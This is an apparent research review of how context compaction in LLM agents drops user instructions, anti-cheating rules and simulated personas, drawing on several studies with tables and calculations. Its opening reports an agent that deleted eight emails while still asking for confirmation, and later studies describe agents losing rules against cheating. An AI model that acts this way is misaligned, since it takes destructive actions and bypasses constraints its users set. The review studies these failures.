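Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the violations from 30 to 13, so an agent can also violate an instruction that is in its context. In one session, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails. The percentages are less certain than 100 sessions would suggest, because the five continuations of each run share a summary, which leaves only 20 summaries. Five of them kept the instruction.

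### The CONPACT tests

Wang and colleagues then built a larger evaluation, CONPACT, around 15 instructions they call side constraints, with three of each of five types. A side constraint governs how the system carries out a task. Removing it would change which behaviour is acceptable but not the task itself. It stays in force until the user changes or withdraws it, or until its scope ends. The last column of the table gives the nearest counterpart in a person, which is a loose match at best.

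| Type | What it governs | One of the three instructions | Nearest counterpart in a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | Draft messages, but never send them | Things she would refuse to do |
| Information | What it may read or pass on | Never write the user's phone number into a file | Discretion |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Restate the question before answering | Reasoning habits |
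| Preference | Which of several equally good answers it picks | Use metric units | Priorities |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use only bullet points | Writing style |

Each instruction went into 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens each: 50 chats, 50 tool-using agent runs and 50 research runs. Each chat was stitched together from about 128 shorter conversations on related topics, and each agent run from about seven shorter runs. Each research run was a single, unbroken piece of work. In the standard condition, the instruction appeared once, in the user's first message, after the words "For the rest of this session". Compaction made the histories 182 times shorter on average, leaving a few hundred tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the instruction, and its labels matched a human annotator's in all 50 cases that both labelled.

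| Compactor | Tool-use runs | Research runs | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
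| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

These figures average 17 per cent, which mostly describes small models at very strong compression. The two methods that write no new text kept almost nothing. The three openly available models (the Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss rows) kept 9 per cent on average, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 50 per cent, although it worked on histories of 220,000 tokens.

The share of instructions kept depended heavily on the prompt. The Pi prompt, which the agent framework OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's default has none. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98.0 per cent of the instructions in research runs, up from 26.0 per cent, but only 6.7 per cent in chats, down from 28.3 per cent. The chats contain hundreds of user messages, which may make it harder to recognise that an instruction from the first message still applies.

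For the chats, Wang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the compactor to preserve every lasting constraint. Retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent with Qwen3. A separate extractor that recorded constraints outside the summary, however, retained 90.3 per cent.

### From presence to behaviour

An instruction matters only if it changes what the agent does, so Wang and colleagues also put a two-choice question to gpt-oss-120b after each compaction. One answer complied with the instruction and the other broke it. Take the tool-use runs that gpt-oss-120b had summarized with the Pi prompt:

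| What the model had in its context | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 46.1% |
| Full history with the instruction | 65.1% |
| Summary of the history with the instruction | 60.7% |
| Summary with the instruction added after it | 98.4% |

Wang and colleagues calculate what they call effective retention, which has the same form as the retained share except that it compares the result with the last row of the table:

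effective retention = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 0.28

The retained share compares the result after compaction with the result from the full history, which gives (60.7 − 46.1) / (65.1 − 46.1), or 0.77. Effective retention is much lower, at 0.28, because it counts some failures of attention in a long context as compaction losses. Even without compaction, the model often ignored an instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier. The retained share is the fairer comparison for deciding how often a simulation should compact, but effective retention better reflects how far the agent falls short of what it could do with the instruction right in front of it.

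Both figures may be too high. After LLMLingua-2 compressed the same histories, GPT-5.4 found no trace of any instruction, yet the model still complied 50.1 per cent of the time. That is four points above the baseline, which would give a retained share of 0.21 even though the instructions had completely disappeared. Apart from noise, the likely reason is that shortening the context changes the model's answers regardless of content. The score with no person supplied should therefore also come from a compacted history, so that the two scores differ only in whether a person was supplied.

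Wang and colleagues got much the same result with a less crude test of behaviour than multiple-choice questions. For six of the instructions, they let the model write its own reply or use tools. Among the cases that GPT-5.4 could judge, the model complied in 31.8 per cent when it had only the summary and in 99.7 per cent when the instruction came after the summary.

### Length, position, repetition and wording

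Compactors kept much more of the instructions when histories were short. In tool-use runs of 10,000 tokens, the best compactors kept about 90 per cent, and the rate fell steadily as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens on average about a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 about one of 100,000, so the summary of the longer history had to cover about ten times as much material in nearly the same space.

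*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four other set-ups, with two Llama models and two gpt-oss models. As the inputs grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the summaries only tripled, from 981 tokens to 3,015. Changing the prompt from "concise" to "very detailed" made little difference. An operator probably can't keep more detail about a simulated person just by asking for a longer summary.

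Where an instruction appeared in the history mattered almost as much as length. In the tool-use runs, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 per cent of the instructions from the first user message, 57 per cent of those from the middle and 80 per cent of those from the most recent message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the compaction prompt, which comes at the end. Their explanation is supported by the runs with half the history, where retention rose to 59 per cent for the first message and 70 per cent for the middle, but only to 81 per cent for the most recent message, which was already close to the prompt.

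If an agent simulating a researcher starts by reading interviews about that person, the interviews sit at the beginning of the run history, where the first compaction is most likely to drop them. A passage that the agent looks up again shortly before compaction is more likely to be kept.

Repeating an instruction also helped. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, retention in the chats rose quickly as the number of messages containing the instruction went from one to ten, then levelled off by about thirty. Emphasis helped a little in the tool-use runs, where the same compactor kept 9.1 per cent of plainly worded instructions, 18.5 per cent of those that began with "For the rest of this session", 22.0 per cent of those the user called important, and 24.1 per cent of those with both.

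Because a lone instruction about metric units inserted into an unrelated conversation might be unusually easy to lose, Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, along with the 100,000-token runs in which coding agents had worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints, though they didn't test GPT-5.4-mini on these. Keeping only the last five turns, which had saved almost nothing in the other tests, preserved 17.5 per cent, because some agents had restated the constraint as they worked.

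Salle and colleagues report that constraints survived compaction much more often in real use. In 44 Claude Code sessions, they found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them, or about 75 per cent according to a judge from another model family. These sessions involved different models, and many of the constraints described what the agent was building, so a summary of the work would naturally mention them.

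The choice of model also matters when the rules have little to do with the next step. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, although the compaction prompt listed constraints among the things to keep, and later summaries dropped more. Across all compactions in a run, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

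### Habits may go before priorities

Preferences were among the instructions kept most often in CONPACT when a model wrote the summary. Averaged over the three kinds of history, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 per cent of them. That was the highest rate for any type of instruction among the compactors that Wang and colleagues compared this way. Every compactor kept instructions about process least often on average.

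The ranking is rough, because each type had only three instructions and one unusual sentence could change the order. Most of the advantage for preferences came from the research runs, where the same compactor kept 55 per cent of them. Two of the three preferences were about which papers to recommend and which sources to cite, so they may have survived because they were relevant to the research. In the tool-use runs, instructions about information were kept slightly more often than preferences (53 per cent against 51), and instructions about action sometimes did no better than those about process.

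In the Claude Code sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. They point out that an agent can often recover a requirement from the half-finished product, but not an instruction about its own conduct.

The researcher's priorities are somewhat like preferences, since both settle a choice between acceptable options. Her reasoning habits are more like process instructions. An agent can skip restating a question before answering it, or writing down in advance which result would refute an idea, without visibly damaging the answer. If the resemblance holds, a summary will tend to lose her reasoning habits (items 10 to 12 of her inventory) before her priorities (items 6 to 9), and the simulation would keep roughly her priorities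 after it had stopped reasoning as she does.

But none of these experiments compacted a simulated person. The order is an inference from results on instructions, and there are reasons to expect a simulated person to survive compaction either better or worse than an instruction does.

In CONPACT's standard condition, a user stated each constraint only once, but a simulated person's character shows in many turns. The researcher might check a surprisingly good result for faults a dozen times between Monday and Thursday, and both the repetition test and the GitHub constraints suggest that such repetition helps. She would also show some of these habits shortly before each compaction, when details are most likely to survive.

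However, the repetition test repeated one explicit sentence. A habit recurs in different forms, and the simulation may never state it, so the compactor may record only the separate instances. Many compaction prompts also mention the user's constraints or preferences, so the summary has a place for a user's instructions but not for a simulated person's habits.

Even the comparison for priorities is generous, because a preference for metric units, unlike the researcher's priorities, has no limit that a summary could drop. GPT-5.4 also counted a paraphrased or shortened instruction as retained if an assistant could still recover the original, so "prefers methods she can explain" might pass as item 7. CONPACT has no type that resembles a belief with a probability, so it can't show whether the researcher's beliefs would be dropped before or after her habits.

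### Two summaries of the same history

A person's details may survive one compaction but not another, even when the history is the same. Cim and colleagues had each of four models summarize the same input ten times with the same prompt, at six input lengths from 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. Models generate text partly at random, so some variation is normal.

They measured the spread in length as the standard deviation divided by the mean. To compare content, they converted each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the similarity between pairs, where 1 means the same content.

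| Model | Spread in length, 4,000 tokens | Spread in length, 96,000 tokens | Similarity, 4,000 tokens | Similarity, 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 42.9% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.8% | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.4% | 171.6% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

With all four models, summaries of the longest inputs varied more than summaries of the shortest ones, although the variation rose and fell at the lengths in between. A spread of 171.6 per cent probably means that one or two of the ten summaries were far longer than the rest. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. The similarity score can't show which facts appear in some summaries but not others, since two summaries may differ in wording, emphasis or what they leave out.

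This variation matters when someone runs several copies of the same person. Ten copies of the researcher could share Monday's history word for word and start Tuesday from ten different summaries, one with her rule about refuting ideas and another without it. The variation also makes a single compaction a weak test of a compactor. Suppose each of her 12 inventory items has an even chance of surviving, independently of the others. If the same compactor summarised the same history twice, the number of items kept would differ by three or more about 31 per cent of the time. So a builder who tried two compaction prompts once each, and saw eight items survive with one and five with the other, would have little reason to prefer the first.

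## What changes when summaries are summarized again

The compactor writes each new summary from the previous one, so a detail missing from one summary is usually missing from all later ones. Tirmazi and colleagues therefore call a single compaction the most favourable case for the agent.

### The arithmetic of repeated compaction

In the simplest model, every item in the researcher's inventory has the same probability p of surviving each compaction, independent of the other items and of earlier compactions. A lost item never returns. The expected number of items left after n compactions is then 12 × pⁿ.

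| Chance of surviving one compaction | Items left after 1 | After 3 | After 6 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.90 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

A compactor that keeps 95 per cent of the items each time would look almost perfect in a single test, but by Thursday, after six compactions, it would have lost about three of the twelve. The chance that all twelve survive is 0.95⁷², or 2.5 per cent. For an even chance of keeping all twelve, p would have to be about 0.99. The last column is for an agent with a low token limit, which may compact fifty times over the same work.

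These probabilities are not far from some measured ones. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, most models on one benchmark kept 92 to 100 per cent of their computed values after every rewrite of their working memory. Computed values are task state, though, and the researcher's convictions are probably more like the three rules against cheating that agents had in the programming runs. The first summary in those runs kept 69 per cent of the rules.

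In the model, older items are also less likely to remain in the context. With p at 0.9, an item that the agent read in an interview on Monday morning has a 53 per cent chance of surviving six compactions, while a conclusion the simulation reached just before the sixth has a 90 per cent chance. By Thursday the summary will therefore tend to hold more of the simulation's recent conclusions and less of what the real researcher said.

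### Why the survival rate is unlikely to be constant

An item with a fixed place in the summary, such as a line under a heading for constraints, will probably stay there because the next compactor only has to copy it, while an item mentioned in passing may be dropped at any compaction. Suppose six of the twelve items have a 98 per cent chance of surviving each compaction and the other six have a 42 per cent chance. The average is 70 per cent, so the first compaction leaves 8.4 items, as in the last row of the table. But after six compactions, 5.3 items remain, nearly all from the first group, compared with 1.4 if every item had a 70 per cent chance each time.

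Salle and colleagues report a decline of this slower kind. On average, summaries had dropped 0.92 of the study's three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth, 2.41 at the fifteenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. If 69 per cent of the rules had survived each compaction, almost none would have been left by the tenth, yet about a third were. These averages pool three models that differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped few rules and rarely compacted, so the later averages come mostly from OpenAI's models, which dropped more. The decline within a single run may therefore be even slower.

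Another experiment shows losses speeding up after the first round. *Facts as First Class Objects* describes an 88-turn project conversation containing 20 unusual decisions, each stated once, such as a limit of seven retries where three is the default. A model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarized the summary. Zahn and Chana averaged the results over five runs:

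| | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one compaction | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| After two | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| After three | 46% | 1% | 53% |

If each compaction had kept 91 per cent, 83 per cent would have remained after two and 75 per cent after three. Testing this compactor only once would have greatly overestimated what survived later compactions. Part of the reason may be that total compression rose from 9-fold to 17-fold and then 31-fold, so the later summaries had less room for each decision. Zahn and Chana are promoting their own memory design, which scored 100 per cent.

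The simple model also counts each item as either present or gone, although an item can survive in a vaguer form. Suppose that at each compaction an exact item has an 80 per cent chance of staying exact, a 15 per cent chance of becoming vague and a 5 per cent chance of disappearing, while a vague item has an 80 per cent chance of staying vague and a 20 per cent chance of disappearing. After six compactions, an average of 3.1 of twelve exact items would still be exact and 3.5 would be vague. A checker who accepts "values methods she can explain" as a trace of the 10 per cent limit would count between six and seven survivors, although the simulation could act correctly on only about three.

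Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, say that researchers almost never measure repeated compaction, and they ran a small test of it. A model read a long document in pieces and periodically replaced its working memory with a summary. At the end it recalled between 33 and 56 per cent of twelve facts from the document, and it did worst when it had summarized most often. It recalled about 95 per cent when the pieces were kept in an archive and fetched when needed. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is tiny by current standards, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much a modern agent would lose. Colaco and Lahjouji had also predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of compactions. The result doesn't clearly support this, since the model lost roughly half the facts at every summarizing frequency tested.

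### Notes that a model keeps rewriting

Repeated rewriting can do harm even when all the evidence is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn past attempts at a task into general advice and revise it as more attempts come in. The tasks included household chores, science experiments and shopping in simulated environments, as well as ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids.

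One study compared advice written from all the attempts at once with advice updated after each problem or small batch. On household chores, the continually updated advice scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower, although both versions were based on the same attempts.

The starkest result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model saw the correct solution at every update. With advice written in one go, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. With continual updates, it failed 46 per cent of them. (The abstract gives the failure rate as 54 per cent, but elsewhere in the paper that is roughly the share GPT-5.4 still solved.)

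When puzzles are chosen because a model has solved them, its accuracy can fall on a second try by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten, so most of the drop came with repeated updates. Newer models given full control of their own notes improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 per cent without memory to 80 per cent and then fell to 68 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 per cent to 58 per cent and then fell to 48 per cent, which was still better than having no notes.

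Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms, and each could affect a record of a person:

- **Grouping things that don't belong together.** When the model had to update its advice at every step, it routinely merged puzzles of different types, although it could tell the types apart when it was free to wait. A compactor could in the same way file the researcher's relative trust in automated checking (item 5) under her doubts.
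- **Losing the conditions under which a lesson applies.** Advice about picking up and placing an object misled the agent when the object also had to be cleaned. The researcher's willingness to accept a less effective method has a condition of this kind, the 10 per cent limit in item 7.
- **Fitting the advice too closely to a narrow run of examples.** After many similar puzzles, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Four days on one project are also a narrow run of examples. Her habit of looking for measurement faults might shrink to a note about checking one particular script.

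Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out which part of an update does the damage, by restricting what the model could see or change. Accuracy was 43.2 per cent when the model could rewrite old entries and 50.0 per cent when it could only add new ones. It rose to 70.0 per cent when the model also couldn't see the old entries while writing, and to 76.6 per cent with the raw attempts and no advice. Hiding the old entries made a larger difference than preventing rewrites, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. This suggests that an early mistake does much of its harm by shaping how the model interprets later evidence. An ordinary compactor always sees the previous summary, so if Monday's summary describes the researcher as a sceptic, the compactor may interpret Tuesday's routine check as more scepticism.

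Advice for solving puzzles differs from a summary of a run, and the score measures whether the advice helps, not whether it is complete. Repeated compaction can also leave task performance intact. Salle and colleagues found no relation between the number of compactions and the score for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even in GPT-5.4 runs with 16 or more compactions. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex got worse, starting around the eighth compaction. In those benchmarks, the agent's progress was in files it could reread. A laboratory that monitors only how well its simulated researcher's experiments are going might therefore not notice that she has lost her convictions.

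### Does repetition exaggerate a preference?

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a preference might grow stronger through repeated summaries. A user says he likes mildly spicy food. A later summary records that he likes spicy food, and the next that he loves very spicy food, until the agent recommends wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. Lam and colleagues label this as an illustration. They did not run a model through these steps or count how often preferences grow stronger rather than weaker.

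The paper proposes the Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework (SSGM) and supports it with a theorem. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T summaries is at most T × ε. If the system corrects its memory against an untouched log every N steps, the error stays below about N × ε plus whatever error the correction leaves. These are upper limits that the actual error may not reach, since successive errors could cancel out. Lam and colleagues leave the hypothesis that error grows roughly linearly for others to test.

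The proposed measure of drift compares numerical representations of the overall meaning of the memory and the log. It would probably miss much of what matters in a simulated person, because a text that gives her doubt as 60 per cent is nearly identical in topic and wording to one that gives it as 90.

The example is still worth taking seriously, because *You don't need long context* observes that model-written summaries tend to overemphasize whatever an agent's history repeats, whether or not it matters for later work. In a simulation, this bias could compound. A summary that calls the researcher sceptical could lead the simulation to voice more doubts, which would enter the new history and make the next summary emphasize scepticism even more. None of the experiments above tested whether this happens.

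### Does retelling move a text towards the typical?

Psychologists have long had people retell a story from one person to the next to study how it changes. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did the same with six language models, now several generations old. Each chain started from one of 20 texts written by people, and the model processed its own previous output 50 times. The researchers asked it either to rephrase the text without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They tracked how rude, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step.

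For each property they fitted a straight line across the chains:

value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text towards the same value, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. The strength of the pull is 1 − s. If s is 0.25, a text ends the chain a quarter as far from the attractor as it started.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor, but the attractors varied widely in strength. They were weakest when the instruction was to rephrase the text and strongest when it was to continue it. Rudeness fell almost to zero within a few steps, while positivity largely kept its original spread under rephrasing. The direction of change sometimes differed between models, with some making texts longer and others shorter.

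So unusual content does sometimes move towards what is typical of the model, rather than what is typical of people. A compaction prompt is closer to the instruction to rephrase than to the others, which suggests a weaker effect, although a compactor also has to shorten the text. The experiment didn't measure beliefs. It most directly suggests that a sharp-tongued researcher would lose that trait early, partly because developers train models not to be rude. Perez and colleagues also cite earlier chains by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which models showed human-like biases, including one towards gender stereotypes. That bias is closer to the worry about simulated people, because a stereotype replaces particular facts with a common view.

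### Dropped, weakened or replaced

Suppose that on Tuesday the simulated researcher sees an improved score and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that longer training caused it, rather than the new method. Most of her colleagues would credit the method. Later summaries can fail to preserve her belief in three ways.

| Outcome | What a later summary contains | What the simulation probably does |
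|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Nothing about the cause | Gives whatever answer the model finds most plausible |
| Weakened | "Is concerned about the effect of longer training" | Mentions the concern and carries on |
| Replaced by the common view | "The new method improved the score" | Builds on the method as if she had endorsed it |

At 70 per cent, the real researcher would first repeat the comparison with equal training. None of the three summaries would reliably lead the simulation to do the same.

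Summaries seem to drop details much more often than they replace them outright, at least after one compaction. Of the 269 constraints from real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues checked, the next summary lost about 50 and contradicted only three. But when an agent has to act without a lost detail, it can still fall back on the common view. *Facts as First Class Objects* says that after losing a decision, the model went ahead with the usual default with full confidence. The paper makes this observation in its text, but its results count only whether decisions were correct, partly correct or lost.

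A model may be more willing to admit that it lacks information when someone asks for a fact. In another test in that paper, Claude answered 20 questions from a short summary of 2,000 drug measurements. It got 8 right and said it didn't have the information for the other 12. But a model playing the researcher has been told to answer as she would, and she would know her own opinion, so the model has less reason to say it doesn't know.

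Weakening is harder to measure. Only 9 per cent of the project decisions were partly correct after one compaction and 1 per cent after two, which might mean that a vague item is often about to be lost. But those decisions were mostly definite choices, such as which database to use, and a belief held at 70 per cent can become vague in many more ways.

An operator often can't tell from the simulation's answers alone whether a belief was dropped or replaced, because the simulation may credit the new method in both cases. The summary shows which happened, if the operator can read it. If the belief was only dropped, fresh evidence or another look at Tuesday's results could lead the simulation back to the researcher's doubt. A replacement, however, leaves a definite conclusion under her name in the summary, and the next compactor is likely to copy it.

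## Telling loss through compaction from other causes of a changed character

If a simulated researcher sounds like a generic assistant on Thursday, after six compactions since Monday, compaction is the obvious explanation. Many people who run agents for long periods say that compaction made their agent lose its personality. *The SOUL.md Pattern* (2026) describes an agent that is helpful at 2 pm but by 4 pm, "after a context reset or compaction", has gone back to "factory defaults". *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) relays reports from OpenClaw users that the agent seemed like two different entities before and after a compaction. OpenClaw's developers responded to the complaint by changing their compactor, and their March release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list a fix that keeps the language of the summary consistent "so persona drift is reduced after auto-compaction".

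These reports show that users noticed a change, but none compares the agent after compaction with the same agent just before it. ClawSouls' *Context Compaction Kills Personality* describes a loss of character that begins around message 150 and is complete by message 300, and attributes it to compaction. But compaction happens at a single moment, and a change spread over 150 messages could just as easily come from the messages themselves.

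At least three other explanations fit the same complaint:

- The character had already changed, and nobody asked a revealing question until after the compaction.
- The persona block never reached the model, or stopped reaching it at some point.
- The work in the context changed the agent's manner of answering, such as its tone or its readiness to give opinions, without removing anything about the person.

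The right repair depends on the cause. A better compaction prompt does nothing for an agent whose persona file never loaded.

### Did the character change before the compaction?

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the timing on real work. They collected 57 long sessions (32 from Claude Code and 25 from Codex) from 29 people. Most sessions were software projects, and eight were research or manuscript writing. The scaffolds had compacted the context 169 times in all.

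A question put to an agent in the middle of its work becomes part of the history and may change what the agent does next. Ding and colleagues therefore put the question, which they call a probe, to a copy of the context from a chosen step, record the answer and discard the copy. They also give the same model the probe after a filler text of meaningless words with the same length and pattern of turns, to separate the effect of the session's content from the effect of a long context.

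The main probes were five questions about the model as a programmer, such as which programming language it likes best. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which context it came from. An answer that begins "I don't have personal preferences" can score 3, while one that simply picks Python and praises it scores 0. The measure of change is then:

gap = average score after the filler − average score after the real session

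Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the real session. The model had become less like a cautious assistant and talked more like someone with tastes of its own. People usually complain of the reverse, that an agent with a distinct character turns into a generic assistant. The result matters for simulated people because it shows that a stretch of ordinary work can change how a model answers.

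Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 of them had a gap of at least 0.30. For four Anthropic models they also measured when the gap appeared:

| Model | Gap at step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
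| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Each value is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, but the pattern is clear enough. In three of the four models, most of the change happened more than a thousand steps before the session's first compaction, at step 1,338. A user who first asked a personal question at step 1,400 would have noticed the change just after a compaction that did not cause it.

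Ding and colleagues measured the effect of compaction itself by running Claude Sonnet 5 on copies from just before and just after compactions in all the sessions. The gap changed by an average of −0.03 (confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019). They had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 of zero as not meaningful, and the whole interval lies inside that margin.

The margin is wide relative to this model's average gap, though, which was only 0.165 across the sessions. The data rule out a compaction that fully restored the original manner, which would have changed the gap by about −0.17, but not one that undid up to 45 per cent of the shift. In the session used for the 23 models, the "after" copies also came about 100 steps after each compaction, so an effect that wore off quickly could have gone undetected.

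The details of the session seem to matter little. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the real history, or substituted one from an unrelated session, the model's manner shifted by about the same amount. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. The models still described themselves correctly when asked who they were. So the content of agentic work changes how at least some models answer in general. In results from September 2026, the gap ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra to 1.20 for Claude Opus 5.

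### Why a successful reminder proves little

An operator who suspects that compaction removed the character will probably remind the agent who it is and take the character's return as confirmation. Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of about 78 tokens with two short exchanges. One states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the other shows a bare one-line answer to a request for a shell command. They compared the reminder with placebos of the same shape but unrelated to the assistant's character, using Claude Sonnet 5 on ten of the sessions.

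| Inserted into the context | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: writing short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo: summarizing in numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos produced a quarter to a half of the reminder's gain, so any short, tidy exchange apparently returns the model partway to its usual manner. The reminder's content accounts for the rest, and its effect hadn't faded 100 messages later.

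The reminder also worked on models that had not changed. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after the filler and 0.93 after the real session, so the work had no measurable effect on it, but the reminder raised its score to 2.77. If an operator tells the simulated researcher to be sceptical and she then sounds sceptical, this shows only that the model follows instructions.

The measured size of the shift depends on the judge model. Ding and colleagues had five judge models from different families score the answers of Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap ranged from 0.166 with the original judge to −0.116 with a GPT judge, whose scores implied that the real sessions made the model slightly more assistant-like. The consensus of all five was 0.037, about 1 per cent of the scale. The judges' scores agreed about which models changed more than others.

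Measures that need no judge also show a change. When told to output one shell command and nothing else, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically wrote about seven and a half times as much after the real session as after the filler. The judges' disagreement matters less for the effect of compaction, because a consistently harsh judge is harsh both before and after. But a judge unable to detect the shift would also report no change across a compaction, so the reliability of the −0.03 depends on the judge's ability to detect the shift.

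Some of the apparent disagreement between judges was noise. With five answers per context, one judge gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a gap of 0.80 and another gave it −0.20. With 125 answers per context, the two judges gave 0.90 and 0.82.

### When the persona block is missing

*SOUL.md Brilliant Idea, Brittle Implementation* lists silent failures to load a persona among the main weaknesses of SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's character. According to Trilogy AI's *Manage OpenClaw memory successfully*, OpenClaw ignores the file and logs no error if it is a link to a location outside the agent's workspace. If changes to the file have no effect in another agent, Hermes, Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes* tells users to check that they edited the right copy, that the file isn't empty, that they restarted the session and that no temporary personality setting is overriding it. In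 most of these cases the character would be missing from the first message, even if no one noticed until later.

Some other faults also begin at compaction. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code loads instruction files that belong to a subfolder or apply only to certain files into the message history, and compaction summarizes them with everything else. Claude Code puts the text of skills it has already used back into the context, but it cuts off long ones after a set length and drops the oldest if there are too many. It also rereads up to five of the most recently modified files after compaction, but returns only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. The text of a long interview transcript that nobody has edited recently would therefore be left out, because the file would be neither recent enough nor short enough.

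Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced a case in which the persona block disappeared without any compaction. The case involved Paul, an always-on agent that ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a customized version of OpenClaw. When its user greeted it in February 2026, the agent referred to Paul as somebody else and said it had no direct access to Discord, the messaging service they were using. Between human messages, the scaffold had been sending the agent automated prompts, known as heartbeats, to make it check for new tasks.

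Fraile Navarro first suspected that the heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona. He ran 46 tests with the persona block in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, and the agent never failed. He then read the scaffold's source code and found that it added the persona block when it started a session but not when it resumed one. He confirmed this with a logging proxy, which records the requests sent to the model. Between the first and second turns of a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the 21-message history stayed intact.

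In the main experiment, each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as somebody else, didn't recognise that it was talking to the user on Discord, or answered with the code for acknowledging heartbeats. When resumed turns lacked the block, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 when every turn had it. All ten sessions with just one heartbeat failed, and more heartbeats didn't increase the rate.

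The history alone could sometimes preserve the persona. When Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation full of references to Paul, the agent kept its identity in all 20 sessions without the block. He points out that this changed both who was speaking and what they said, so it isn't clear which change helped.

For an agent that compacts its context, this suggests a combination of causes that neither study tested. Suppose the researcher's persona block disappears on Monday afternoon when the scaffold resumes her session. Recent conversation keeps her in character until the next compaction replaces it with a summary of the work, and she then turns into a generic assistant. The operator would see a sudden change right after compaction, but the fault would be the missing block, which a better summary might hide for a while.

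### A persona in the context and a persona in use

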